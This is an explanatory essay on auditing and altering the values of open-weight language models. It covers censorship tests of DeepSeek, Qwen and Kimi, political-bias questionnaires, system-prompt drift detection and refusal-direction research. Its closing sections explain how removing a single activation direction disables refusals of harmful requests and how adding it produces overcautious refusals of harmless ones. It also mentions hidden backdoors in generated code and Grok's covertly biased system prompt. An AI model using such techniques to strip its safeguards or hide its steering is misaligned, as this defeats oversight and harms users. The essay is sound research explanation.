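# Can users audit and change the values of open-weight AI models in practice?

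## What would it mean to audit or change a model's values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a company's website or app, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained model as files that anyone may download, run on their own machine and alter. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI has published some too.

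Supporters of open weights often claim that people can inspect a downloaded model's values, find its biases and filters, and replace the ones they object to. Here, a "value" is a stable tendency in what a model refuses, asserts, leaves out or favours. The word implies nothing about beliefs or feelings. The claim is too vague to test without specifying what a download contains and who is supposed to inspect and change the model.

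### What a download contains

A model's weights are numbers. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines them as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture (the plan of the calculation), produce an output from a given input. Even a small model has billions of weights, and hardly any means much by itself. A programmer who suspects that an ordinary program blocks a certain word can search the source code for it. Searching a file of weights for the word finds nothing, because the file contains no written rules and the model's response to the word results from a very long chain of arithmetic. Inspecting a model is therefore much less direct than inspecting software, and mostly means running experiments.

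Developers set these numbers by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. In mathematical terms, the goal is to reduce the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where wₜ is the word at position t. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, explains that this works for language because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can easily give each one a probability even though nobody can predict the exact next word. Although the procedure has no explicit target for values, a model trained on a hundred flattering accounts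 of a ruler and one critical account will tend to rate the flattering sentences as more probable, whether or not anyone wanted that.

Post-training then teaches the model to converse, refuse requests and adopt a manner. LeCun describes two common methods. In one, experts write answers and the developer trains the model further on them. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that outputs like the well-rated ones score higher. Developers use this sort of training to teach refusals. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that "legions of workers" instruct commercial models when and how to refuse, but that some harmful requests still get through and users complain that the models turn down innocent ones.

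As LeCun also points out, experts can cover only the common questions. Possible questions are endless and answers cost money, so there is always a long tail of prompts on which nobody trained the model. He complains that models produce nonsense on those prompts. The same gap probably matters for values. On subjects outside the developer's lists, a model will still have tendencies that nobody chose and that quite possibly nobody, including the developer, has examined.

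Some of what a chatbot withholds is due to software or instructions outside the model's weights. In a typical service, the app may first pass a user's message to a separate checking program, which can block it before it reaches the model. The app then adds the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, before the message, and these may direct the model away from certain subjects. After the model writes its answer, the app may check that too and withhold it. Users can find it hard to tell whether a restriction comes from the app, the system prompt or the weights.

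Downloading a model partly separates the behavior that comes from its weights from the behavior that comes from the software around it. The app's checks stay on the company's servers, and the user can leave off any safety filters the developer ships with the weights. Whoever runs the model also decides what the system prompt contains, if there is one. What remains is in the weights. If a company's chatbot keeps refusing a question but the same version of the model keeps answering it on a laptop with an empty system prompt, the cause of the refusal is outside the weights. If both keep refusing, at least part of the cause is in the weights. This comparison takes several tries of each because a model's answers vary. For the same reason that the two can behave differently, a test of a company's chatbot is not a test of the open model behind it, though people often report one as if it were the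 other.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, released in October 2024, is stricter than common usage, which often applies "open source" to any downloadable model. Under the definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, "including to change its output". The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough. An open-weight release need include only the parameters and whatever is needed to run them.

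Model releases fall along a gradient of openness, and few developers share their data and training code, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) doubt that the division into open and closed suits AI, because systems have many parts and their development is complex. The research institute Ai2 is near the open end of the gradient. Its fully open releases include training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), according to its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used the weights, internal representations and training data of Ai2's Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical uses.

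What open-weight developers withhold matters more for auditing a model's values than for changing them. According to the FAQ for the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, training data is important for studying a model, but practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify one. Someone can change how a released model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training the weights further on a small set of new examples. But without the original training data, they lack part of the evidence for where a behaviour came from. So people can change a model's values without understanding them, and presumably a fair amount of tinkering with open models is done this way.

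### Five things to check, and four kinds of people to check them

"Bias" and "censorship" cover several behaviours that need different tests. In an invented example, a user asks a model about a miners' strike that ended with the arrest of its leaders.

| Kind of value | What the model does | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the strike | A list of questions and a count of the refusals |
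| Slant | Answers, but one-sidedly or falsely: the miners were all vandals | A reliable account to compare with the answer |
| Omitted facts | Gives a history of the mine in which every sentence is true and the arrests are missing | A list of facts that a full answer would contain |
| Avoided words | Mentions the arrests as "measures to restore order", never as arrests | Wording from other models, or from the same model on similar events elsewhere |
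| Hidden conditional behaviour | Answers fairly unless the prompt contains some trigger, such as a date or a company's name | The trigger, or a method that works without knowing it |

Refusals are the easiest to find, because the user can see that an answer is missing. Recognizing a slanted answer takes outside knowledge. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about Uyghur detention camps in China, and it answered that there was no evidence they existed. A second model, distilled from the first (trained with the help of its outputs), answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A user who saw only the first answer and had no prior knowledge of the subject would have had no reason to suspect it.

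Omission is harder still to audit. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Willison (2025) reproduces a passage of this working seen by the journalist Jon Keegan, which includes the line "Avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant" and a reminder to emphasise China's policies on ethnic unity and development in Xinjiang. An answer that followed this plan could consist entirely of true sentences. The passage illustrates omission, but it is weak evidence of how R1 generally behaves, because it comes from a single session and a model's written working need not match the computation that produces its answer.

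Companies worry more about hidden conditional behaviour than about the rest, since it could do damage even in uses unrelated to politics. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, relays the concern from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models: even with the weights, nobody can conclusively determine that a model would never insert backdoors (secret ways in for an attacker) into the code it writes.

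The word "reliable" in the table is harder to apply to some answers than to others. A checker can mark an answer wrong if it denies that the camps existed, because that is a matter of fact. But deciding whether an answer about the strike gives enough room to the miners' grievances takes judgement, which is shaped by the checker's own values. Refusals raise this problem much less, which may be one reason people count them so often.

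Who does the checking also matters, because the usual promise is that *anyone* can. An ordinary user can install a program to chat with a model, edit its system prompt and download a copy that somebody else has altered, but does not write machine-learning code. A developer can write a script to send a model ten thousand questions and can follow a published recipe for fine-tuning, but may not be able to judge whether the recipe did what its author promised. Researchers can record a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text), alter them while it runs, and design experiments that distinguish causes from coincidences. An institution such as a university, newspaper or regulator can employ people with all of these skills, pay for the hardware that the largest models need, repeat the work when a new version appears, and publish the results under its own name.

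These categories describe people's resources and training, which are a poor guide to who will notice a problem. A user who grew up in Xinjiang may quickly spot an omission that a group of machine-learning researchers would miss.

### The claim and its first critics

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside a new set of Llama models. He argued that organisations need models they can control and fine-tune themselves, and that open systems should be safer because they "are more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". After DeepSeek released R1, Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, applied the idea directly to values. He wrote that anyone can run the model independently of DeepSeek, "probe it for undesirable behaviors, and modify it to ..." (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

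The claim has since become an industry position. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter to policymakers whose many signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, defines open-weight models as ones "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The letter later describes the people who examine the models' behaviour and develop safeguards for them as "a broad community of researchers and developers", which is a smaller group than "anyone".

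LeCun goes furthest on changing values. In a talk transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he says that once an open platform exists, anybody can fine-tune it to serve a particular population, and that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. He advises Project Tapestry, through which the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, plans to train a shared open model. Members would derive versions "aligned to their own priorities, industries, culture, laws, and values". The AI Alliance's project page, *Project Tapestry*, proposes that they do this with fine-tuning, RLHF and similar methods. The intended members are institutions, industries and nations.

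A weaker claim, that open models allow some auditing, is much easier to accept. The ACLU of Oklahoma, a US civil-liberties group, argues that more open models give researchers and others "a better shot" at finding viewpoint bias, censorship or security traps, and that such problems must be found before they can be fixed. *Auditing AI Bias*, from the Bau Lab, likewise describes DeepSeek as open enough to allow *some* auditing. Nobody in the debate seems to deny this. The dispute is over how much auditing is possible and who can do it.

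David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West gave the best-known sceptical reply in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that the most open systems offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them, which permits certain kinds of oversight and experiment. But they argue that people wrongly apply assumptions from open-source software to AI, where data, human labour and computing power matter as much as the published files, and a few large companies control most of these resources. They therefore think openness alone delivers neither thorough scrutiny nor a shift in who controls the technology. The AI Alliance concedes part of this in its announcement of Tapestry, saying that the institutions that originate a model typically keep control of core decisions about training data, objectives and evaluation.

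James Landay of Stanford made a related objection to the 2026 industry letter. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he grants that people can download a model and keep their data private, but says they still cannot see what it trained on or why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model," he said. "That's open distribution." He is right that the training data are usually missing. But anyone who holds the weights can record and alter what happens inside the model while it runs, so the article overstates the problem when it claims that outsiders can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess. It takes experiments to determine whether this access teaches them more than careful questioning would.

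Zuckerberg has become more cautious about open-sourcing models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reports that he cited the risks of advanced AI and that Meta might release less. Users can only audit and change the models that developers keep publishing.

### When an audit or a change counts as meaningful

A meaningful audit should be able to find something the auditor didn't already know. If someone asks a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre and records that it declines to answer, the record is accurate but almost useless as an audit, because that person very likely knew the outcome beforehand.

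An audit should also show what causes the behaviour. At the simplest level, this means identifying whether a refusal comes from the app, the system prompt or the weights. At a deeper level, it means changing one thing inside the model and checking whether the behaviour changes too, because a pattern that accompanies a slanted answer may not help cause it. Without some understanding of the causes, an auditor can warn people about a model but can do little to help them repair it.

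Auditors should state what their audit could have missed. For some behaviours, they can calculate this. If a fault appears in a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind, the probability that n randomly chosen prompts of that kind all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a thousand such prompts reveal no fault, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than about 3 in every 1,000. This figure applies only to that kind of prompt. It gives no assurance about a fault triggered by a particular phrase that none of the thousand prompts contained, and an honest auditor would mention this in the report.

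After changing a model's values, developers need to test whether the change had the intended effect. People who "uncensor" a model usually want true and complete answers, but a model that no longer refuses may instead give the official version of events at length. The change should also have few unintended effects, such as making the model worse at unrelated tasks or more willing to help with crimes.

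The change also has to last. A system prompt is quick to write, but it works only while it is in place, and its effect may weaken over a long conversation or when the user switches language. Changes to the weights stay in the model file, though later fine-tuning can undo them.

Finally, someone other than the person who made the change should be able to check it. Publishing the altered weights with the method and the test questions makes that possible. With only a download labelled "uncensored", the user has to trust a stranger instead of the original company. Microsoft and its co-signatories acknowledge that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse". They list this as a risk to society, but it is equally a risk to anyone who installs one.

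## What does a user learn by running the model and asking it questions?

The simplest audit is to put the same question to the developer's app, a copy of the model that another company hosts, and a copy on the user's own machine.

### The same question in three places

WIRED made this comparison with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. It concluded that the app filtered some answers and that the model itself was also biased, so running the model outside the app removed only part of the censorship.

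At about the same time, a technology blogger got a more encouraging result from two other open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The blogger asked whether any politically significant event happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. On a laptop, both models gave substantive answers to both questions. DeepSeek's official chat service declined both, while Qwen's answered the first and returned an error message for the second. The blogger concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud, but this doesn't easily explain another of the blogger's results. A DeepSeek model on the servers of Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France, refused the question about 1989 and answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency. As a European host, Nebius had no obvious reason to add such a filter.

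The results most likely conflict because "DeepSeek" refers to a family of models that behave very differently. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and tested them on related models. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 per cent of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 each censored 0.3 per cent or less. This fits Albergotti's report that a DeepSeek model and a model distilled from it responded differently about the Uyghur camps. The full R1 is far too large for a laptop, so someone who installs "DeepSeek-R1" at home is usually running one of the distilled models, and finding no censorship in that copy is almost no evidence about the full model.

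The blogger's test also had two limitations, which the blogger acknowledged. It recorded whether the models answered but not how good the answers were, so it could not have detected slant. The blogger also asked each question only once. By the formula in the previous section, a model that answers a question once could still have a refusal rate as high as 95 per cent on that question, at 95 per cent confidence. The upper bound falls to 63 per cent if the model answers three times out of three, and to about 14 per cent if it answers twenty out of twenty.

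Chinese law helps explain why restrictions appear in both the app and the weights. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe 2023 rules that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment before they open a service to the public, and must prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Software around the model can do the screening, but retraining changes the weights. If a company then publishes those weights, the restriction presumably also affects users whom the rules were never meant to cover.

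### Refusals and stock answers

Counting refusals, a common way to test Chinese models, misses nearly all of R1's evasions. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of the prompts in Naseh and colleagues' collection. It responded to the other 97.3 per cent with stock answers that praised China or repeated the official position without answering the question. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

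In both kinds of censored reply, R1 left its written reasoning blank. This sign is useful because anyone who runs the model can see it without knowing the history of Taiwan, but it does not catch every case. In the session that Jon Keegan saw, R1 did write out its reasoning, so Naseh and colleagues' scheme would probably have classified the answer as uncensored.

Naseh and colleagues' method also shows why an auditor needs a second model for comparison. Before building their own collection, they tried an existing list of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored around 83 per cent of it. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and just happened to have a Chinese setting. Someone who ran that list on R1 alone would have blamed Chinese politics for refusals that an American model also makes. They therefore discarded every prompt that any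 of three models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe, and kept those of the rest that R1 censored. They call R1's censorship of these remaining prompts "local censorship", to distinguish it from the "global censorship" that models everywhere share.

The word "global" is too broad, because all three reference models come from American companies. The filter removes whatever any of them treats as unsafe, whether or not people in other countries agree. The procedure can find values peculiar to R1, but before the analysis begins it removes any value that R1 shares with its American rivals.

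The collection contains only prompts that R1 censored, so it cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, which they had drawn mainly from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories, and more than 90 per cent in 86 of them. The Great Leap Forward had the lowest rate, at 67 per cent. These rates cover only subjects that Chinese censors care about, so a person who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets would encounter censorship far less often.

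The team also tested how much training produces this behaviour. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers added, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science test scores barely changed. An organisation that chooses a model by its benchmark scores would not notice the change.

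### Chinese models against the rest

Pan and Xu ran a broader test on four Chinese and five American models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, and measured how often the model refused, how long its answers were, and how often an answer was "completely inaccurate", meaning it failed to convey the key facts. An acceptable answer about Gao Yu, for instance, has to say that she is a journalist and was arrested.

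When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. A version of Llama 2 marketed as "uncensored" had the highest rate among them, which may reflect how Pan and Xu counted refusals. They searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I do not know", so a model that simply didn't know the answer could be counted as refusing. The method agreed with other evaluations of the same answers more than 90 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to show the gap between the Chinese and American models but not to rank the American ones.

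The models rank differently on accuracy than on refusals. BaiChuan, which refused most, had the lowest rate of complete inaccuracy among the Chinese models, at about 8 per cent. DeepSeek had the highest, at around 22 per cent. The American models for which Pan and Xu report accuracy ranged from 6 to 10 per cent, so some of the errors are ordinary ignorance. Others are harder to explain that way. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. For a user who doesn't know the subject, a model that refuses more may well be safer than one that answers more but gets more wrong.

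Pan and Xu then tested whether censorship explains the gap. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The language of the question should matter a great deal if Chinese training text caused the gap. The gap was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas Chinese models should do badly on harmless political questions too if the cause were weaker technology or different customers. A version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect refused far less often than the later Chinese models, although its academic origins might also explain that.

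This argument is sensible, and Pan and Xu note that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study also provides little evidence about the weights themselves, because they queried the models through the programming interfaces that developers use, where a provider could still be running a filter on its servers.

### Scoring answers against talking points

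The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures slant more directly. CAISI asks a model questions on which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a known line, then checks each answer against a list of the Party's talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that the answers agree with, so an answer that agreed with one of four points would score 25 per cent. People tend to misread the score as the share of answers that are censored.

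In September 2025 CAISI announced that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as four American models. The underlying rates are less alarming than that ratio suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English responses and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

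Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points, about the same share as R1-0528, an updated R1 that CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it has tested. The figure was 7 per cent in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and talking points since the earlier tests, and it warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, so they can't show whether Chinese models were getting worse.

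CAISI has not published a censorship score with every evaluation since. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. Anyone who wants to know how V4 Pro responds to the same questions has to find another source or run their own test.

CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results included a statement by the US commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", so the test plainly had a political purpose. The results can still be accurate, but that purpose affects what they cover. The test used a list of CCP talking points, so it can't be used to tell whether an American model repeats US government talking points.

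### The language of the question

An English speaker who tried Kimi K2 Thinking would have found it fairly open and missed most of the censorship CAISI found in Chinese. Results from other tests differ on how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. In a smaller test reported by StopFake, the Policy Genome project asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine and found that DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, while several of its Russian answers supported the Kremlin's position.

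These tests measured different things. A test of a chatbot covers the whole service, including any company filter, which may well work the same way in every language. Kimi's scores measure the slant of its answers, which probably depends more on the content of the training text in each language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. The English figure was 100 per cent, but only because they had selected prompts that R1 censored in English. Some of the drop in the other languages would have appeared even if R1 treated all languages alike, because R1 can censor a borderline prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The gap between Korean and Farsi is better evidence that R1 treats languages differently, because neither language was used to select the prompts.

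### Political questionnaires and Western models

For Western models, researchers have instead mostly asked where the models fall on the political spectrum. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, summarise this literature as finding that language models tend to express left-leaning or liberal views on social issues and often libertarian ones on economics. In one of the papers they cite, *Large means left*, Exler and colleagues (2025) report that political bias increases with a model's number of parameters. If that holds generally, the small version of an open model that a user tests on a laptop may score as more neutral than the large version.

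A typical test uses a questionnaire written for people. The tester shows the model a statement such as "The government should raise taxes on the rich", asks it to choose from a scale running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and adds up the answers to place the model on a political map or find the party it most resembles. These scores can change a lot even when the model stays the same.

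Part of the reason is that many testers set the model to always give its most probable answer, so that their results are repeatable. A small change in probability can then reverse the answer. Suppose the model can answer only "agree" or "disagree", and d is its score for "agree" minus its score for "disagree". The probability of "agree" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 52.5 per cent if d is 0.1. If a slight rewording lowers d by 0.2, the probability falls to 47.5 per cent. The model then switches from always agreeing to always disagreeing, although the probability has changed by only five percentage points.

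The format of the answer also matters. A model told to pick one option has to take a position even on questions where it would otherwise have laid out both sides. The total score can also depend on whether the options include "neutral", which option comes first and how the tester scores a refusal. A person answering a survey about taxes usually has an opinion already, but a model may have no settled tendency on the subject. Translating the questions can also change the results, because the same sentence can carry different political associations in another language and because the model learnt each language from different writers. Wording may affect tests of censorship too. Pan and Xu note that describing Ai Weiwei as a "pro-democracy activist" or as an "artist" may affect what a model says about him, and their study used only one wording of each question.

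A single questionnaire score is weak evidence of a stable value. The evidence is stronger if the score stays the same when the tester rewords each statement several ways, including a version that reverses its meaning. Even then, the score only shows how the model answers questionnaires. People seldom ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a slogan, and far more often ask it to summarise a debate or draft a letter, where slant would show up in what the model emphasises and leaves out.

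Developers have started to publish their own measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness on its own evaluation. Outsiders who run such a test on a downloaded model can at least be sure that the version they are testing will not change.

The same article gives reason to doubt that Western models are a neutral baseline. It describes evidence that China's controlled information system may affect models built elsewhere through their training data, though it adds that nothing shows Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found evidence of censorship bias in every model it examined, using a trained classifier that separates sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 per cent accuracy. Because the classifier is wrong about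 one text in eleven, it can help compare models over many answers but is too unreliable to judge a single answer.

### Detecting a change without judging it

All of these tests require someone to decide which answers are slanted. Kröger and Barkett avoid that decision by testing only whether a model's answers have changed. They had in mind a company that quietly steers its chatbot towards an ideology, most simply by editing the system prompt. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a biased system prompt that never became public.

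Their method, which they adapt from earlier work by Levin and colleagues, starts with a handful of general questions on a subject such as religion. The auditor asks each question several times and keeps the answers, then does the same at a later date. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, processes every answer. The auditor averages the lists in each batch to get two vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity:

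s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The similarity s is 1 if the two averages point in exactly the same direction and lower if they diverge. But answers vary from one run to the next, so s falls a little below 1 even when nothing has changed. To measure this normal variation, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, recomputes s, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that give an s as low as the original or lower. If it is below 0.05, the test reports a change.

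Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, comparing neutral system prompts with versions that added a religious outlook or belief in a conspiracy theory. They also inserted a conservative Christian outlook into the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. The test was correct in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, with at most one false alarm per model in each experiment. It worked even when the biased prompt included an instruction not to mention the belief and none of the questions related to the conspiracy theory.

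That last result is weaker than it looks, because the system prompt was identical in both batches of the control cases. Kröger and Barkett did not include controls in which the prompt changed in some politically irrelevant way, so the experiments cannot show whether the test responds to ideology specifically or to any edit. They acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. When the method flags a difference, a person still has to read the answers and decide whether the change matters.

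With open weights, an auditor could also use the method to compare a company's chatbot with a downloaded copy of what is supposedly the same model, which Kröger and Barkett do not try. A significant difference would show that the two systems are not identical, but the cause might only be a different randomness setting or a compressed copy of the weights.

### Which of these checks an ordinary user can repeat

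Without programming, a user can ask a question in three places, repeat it twenty times, try it in another language, check for blank reasoning, and compare the answers with those of a second company's model. The full-size models are too large to run on a home computer, but hosting companies often let people chat with them through a web page. The user then has to trust what the company says about which version it is running and whether it has added a system prompt.

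Pan and Xu publish their 145 questions, so anyone can paste a few into a model. Repeating the full study means collecting 14,500 answers from each model, which takes a developer with a script. The questions date from June 2023, so they miss any topic that has become sensitive since. Because they are public, a model developer could also train on them to get a better score. Kröger and Barkett's test needs a script too, but it requires no knowledge of politics until it flags something.

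Most amateurs will struggle to judge the answers. Deciding whether an account of Xinjiang repeats a Chinese Communist Party talking point requires knowing the subject and the Party's phrasing, preferably in Chinese. Researchers increasingly give this work to another language model, as Naseh and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. This makes it practical to judge thousands of answers, but the judgements will reflect any slant the judging model has. Pan and Xu's accuracy measure matched human judgements 83 per cent of the time.

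Ordinary users have one advantage in that they ask about things no researcher would think to put on a list. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. A tourist could just as easily have run into that refusal, but probably wouldn't have known the reason for it.

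## What is a refusal direction, and what does finding one show?

Someone who has a model's weights can record its activations and look for a pattern that accompanies refusal. The best-known such pattern is the refusal direction.

### From two averages to a direction

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, usually a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper. The same geometry applies in a space with thousands of dimensions.

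To find the direction, a researcher gathers some prompts that the model refuses and some that it answers, and records an activation for each at the same place, such as just before the reply begins. The researcher then averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the difference in means:

r = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

Individual prompts differ in length, tone, subject and much else, but the differences unrelated to the split tend to cancel out over many prompts. Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction u, a vector of length one.

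Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (4, 3) on refused prompts and (1, −1) on answered prompts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the refusal direction at unit length is (0.6, 0.8).

The projection of an activation x on this direction measures how far x extends along it:

p = x · u

If a new prompt produces the activation (2, 1), its projection onto the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The part of the activation along the direction is therefore 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this part from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero.

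An auditor can interpret a projection of 2.0 only by comparing it with others. In the example, the refused average has a projection of 4.8 and the answered average −0.2, so the new prompt lies 44 per cent of the way from the answered average to the refused one. The model might well answer this prompt, but it lies closer to the refused average than a typical answered prompt does. The 44 per cent measures the prompt's position between the two averages, not the chance of a refusal.

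### What else the averages pick up

The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to refusal. If the refused prompts are all about Tiananmen Square and the answered ones are all about cooking, the direction will point partly towards China, protest and the year 1989. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a small Qwen3 model that declined questions because it lacked the knowledge to answer them. The raw difference in means also carried information about the topic and how recent the subject was.

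Closely matched prompts reduce the problem. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) paired questions about Chinese politics with similar questions about other subjects. One set matches Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings of 1970, in which American soldiers killed four students. Frank, chief scientist at a company called MACE AI, used small prompt sets, but he is unusually open about how easily small sets mislead.

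One of Frank's experiments shows that finding a pattern that separates two sets of prompts means little. With 48 prompts and activations of about 4,000 numbers each, a simple classifier perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from the rest. It did equally well at separating food from technology, and at sorting prompts that Frank had labelled at random. But in a harder test, where he trained the classifier on five subjects and tested it on a sixth, it identified politically sensitive prompts with 94 to 100 per cent accuracy at each model's best layer, compared with about 50 per cent for random labels.

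Even a real pattern may have no effect on behaviour. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, distinguished political questions internally but refused none in English and about 6 per cent in Chinese.

### Why the causal test needs two halves

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model runs. In one test, they remove the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) in the invented example, and count how often the model still refuses harmful requests. In the other, they add the direction to the activations for harmless requests and count how many the model now refuses. If the direction controls refusal, the refusal rate should fall in the first test and rise in the second.

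A model could stop refusing after a direction is removed because it no longer recognises what the prompt is about, so removal alone doesn't show that the direction represents refusal. Frank found this problem in Qwen3-8B. When he removed a direction for politically sensitive subjects, the model stopped refusing but substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. The direction had evidently carried some of the model's knowledge of the event as well as its tendency to refuse. Removal produced no such substitutions in the three other models he tried.

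Addition alone could also mislead, because a strong enough push towards something like "danger" might cause refusals even if the model's ordinary refusals don't depend on that part of its activations. A direction that passes both halves of the test can at least be used to control refusal, but other directions may do the same, and this one may represent something broader than refusal.

### The original experiment

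Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the idea well known in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran both halves of the test on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing scam, with harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. They first discarded harmful prompts that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, so they were in effect also comparing refused prompts with answered ones.

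The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing a single direction largely disabled these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, one Gemma model refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

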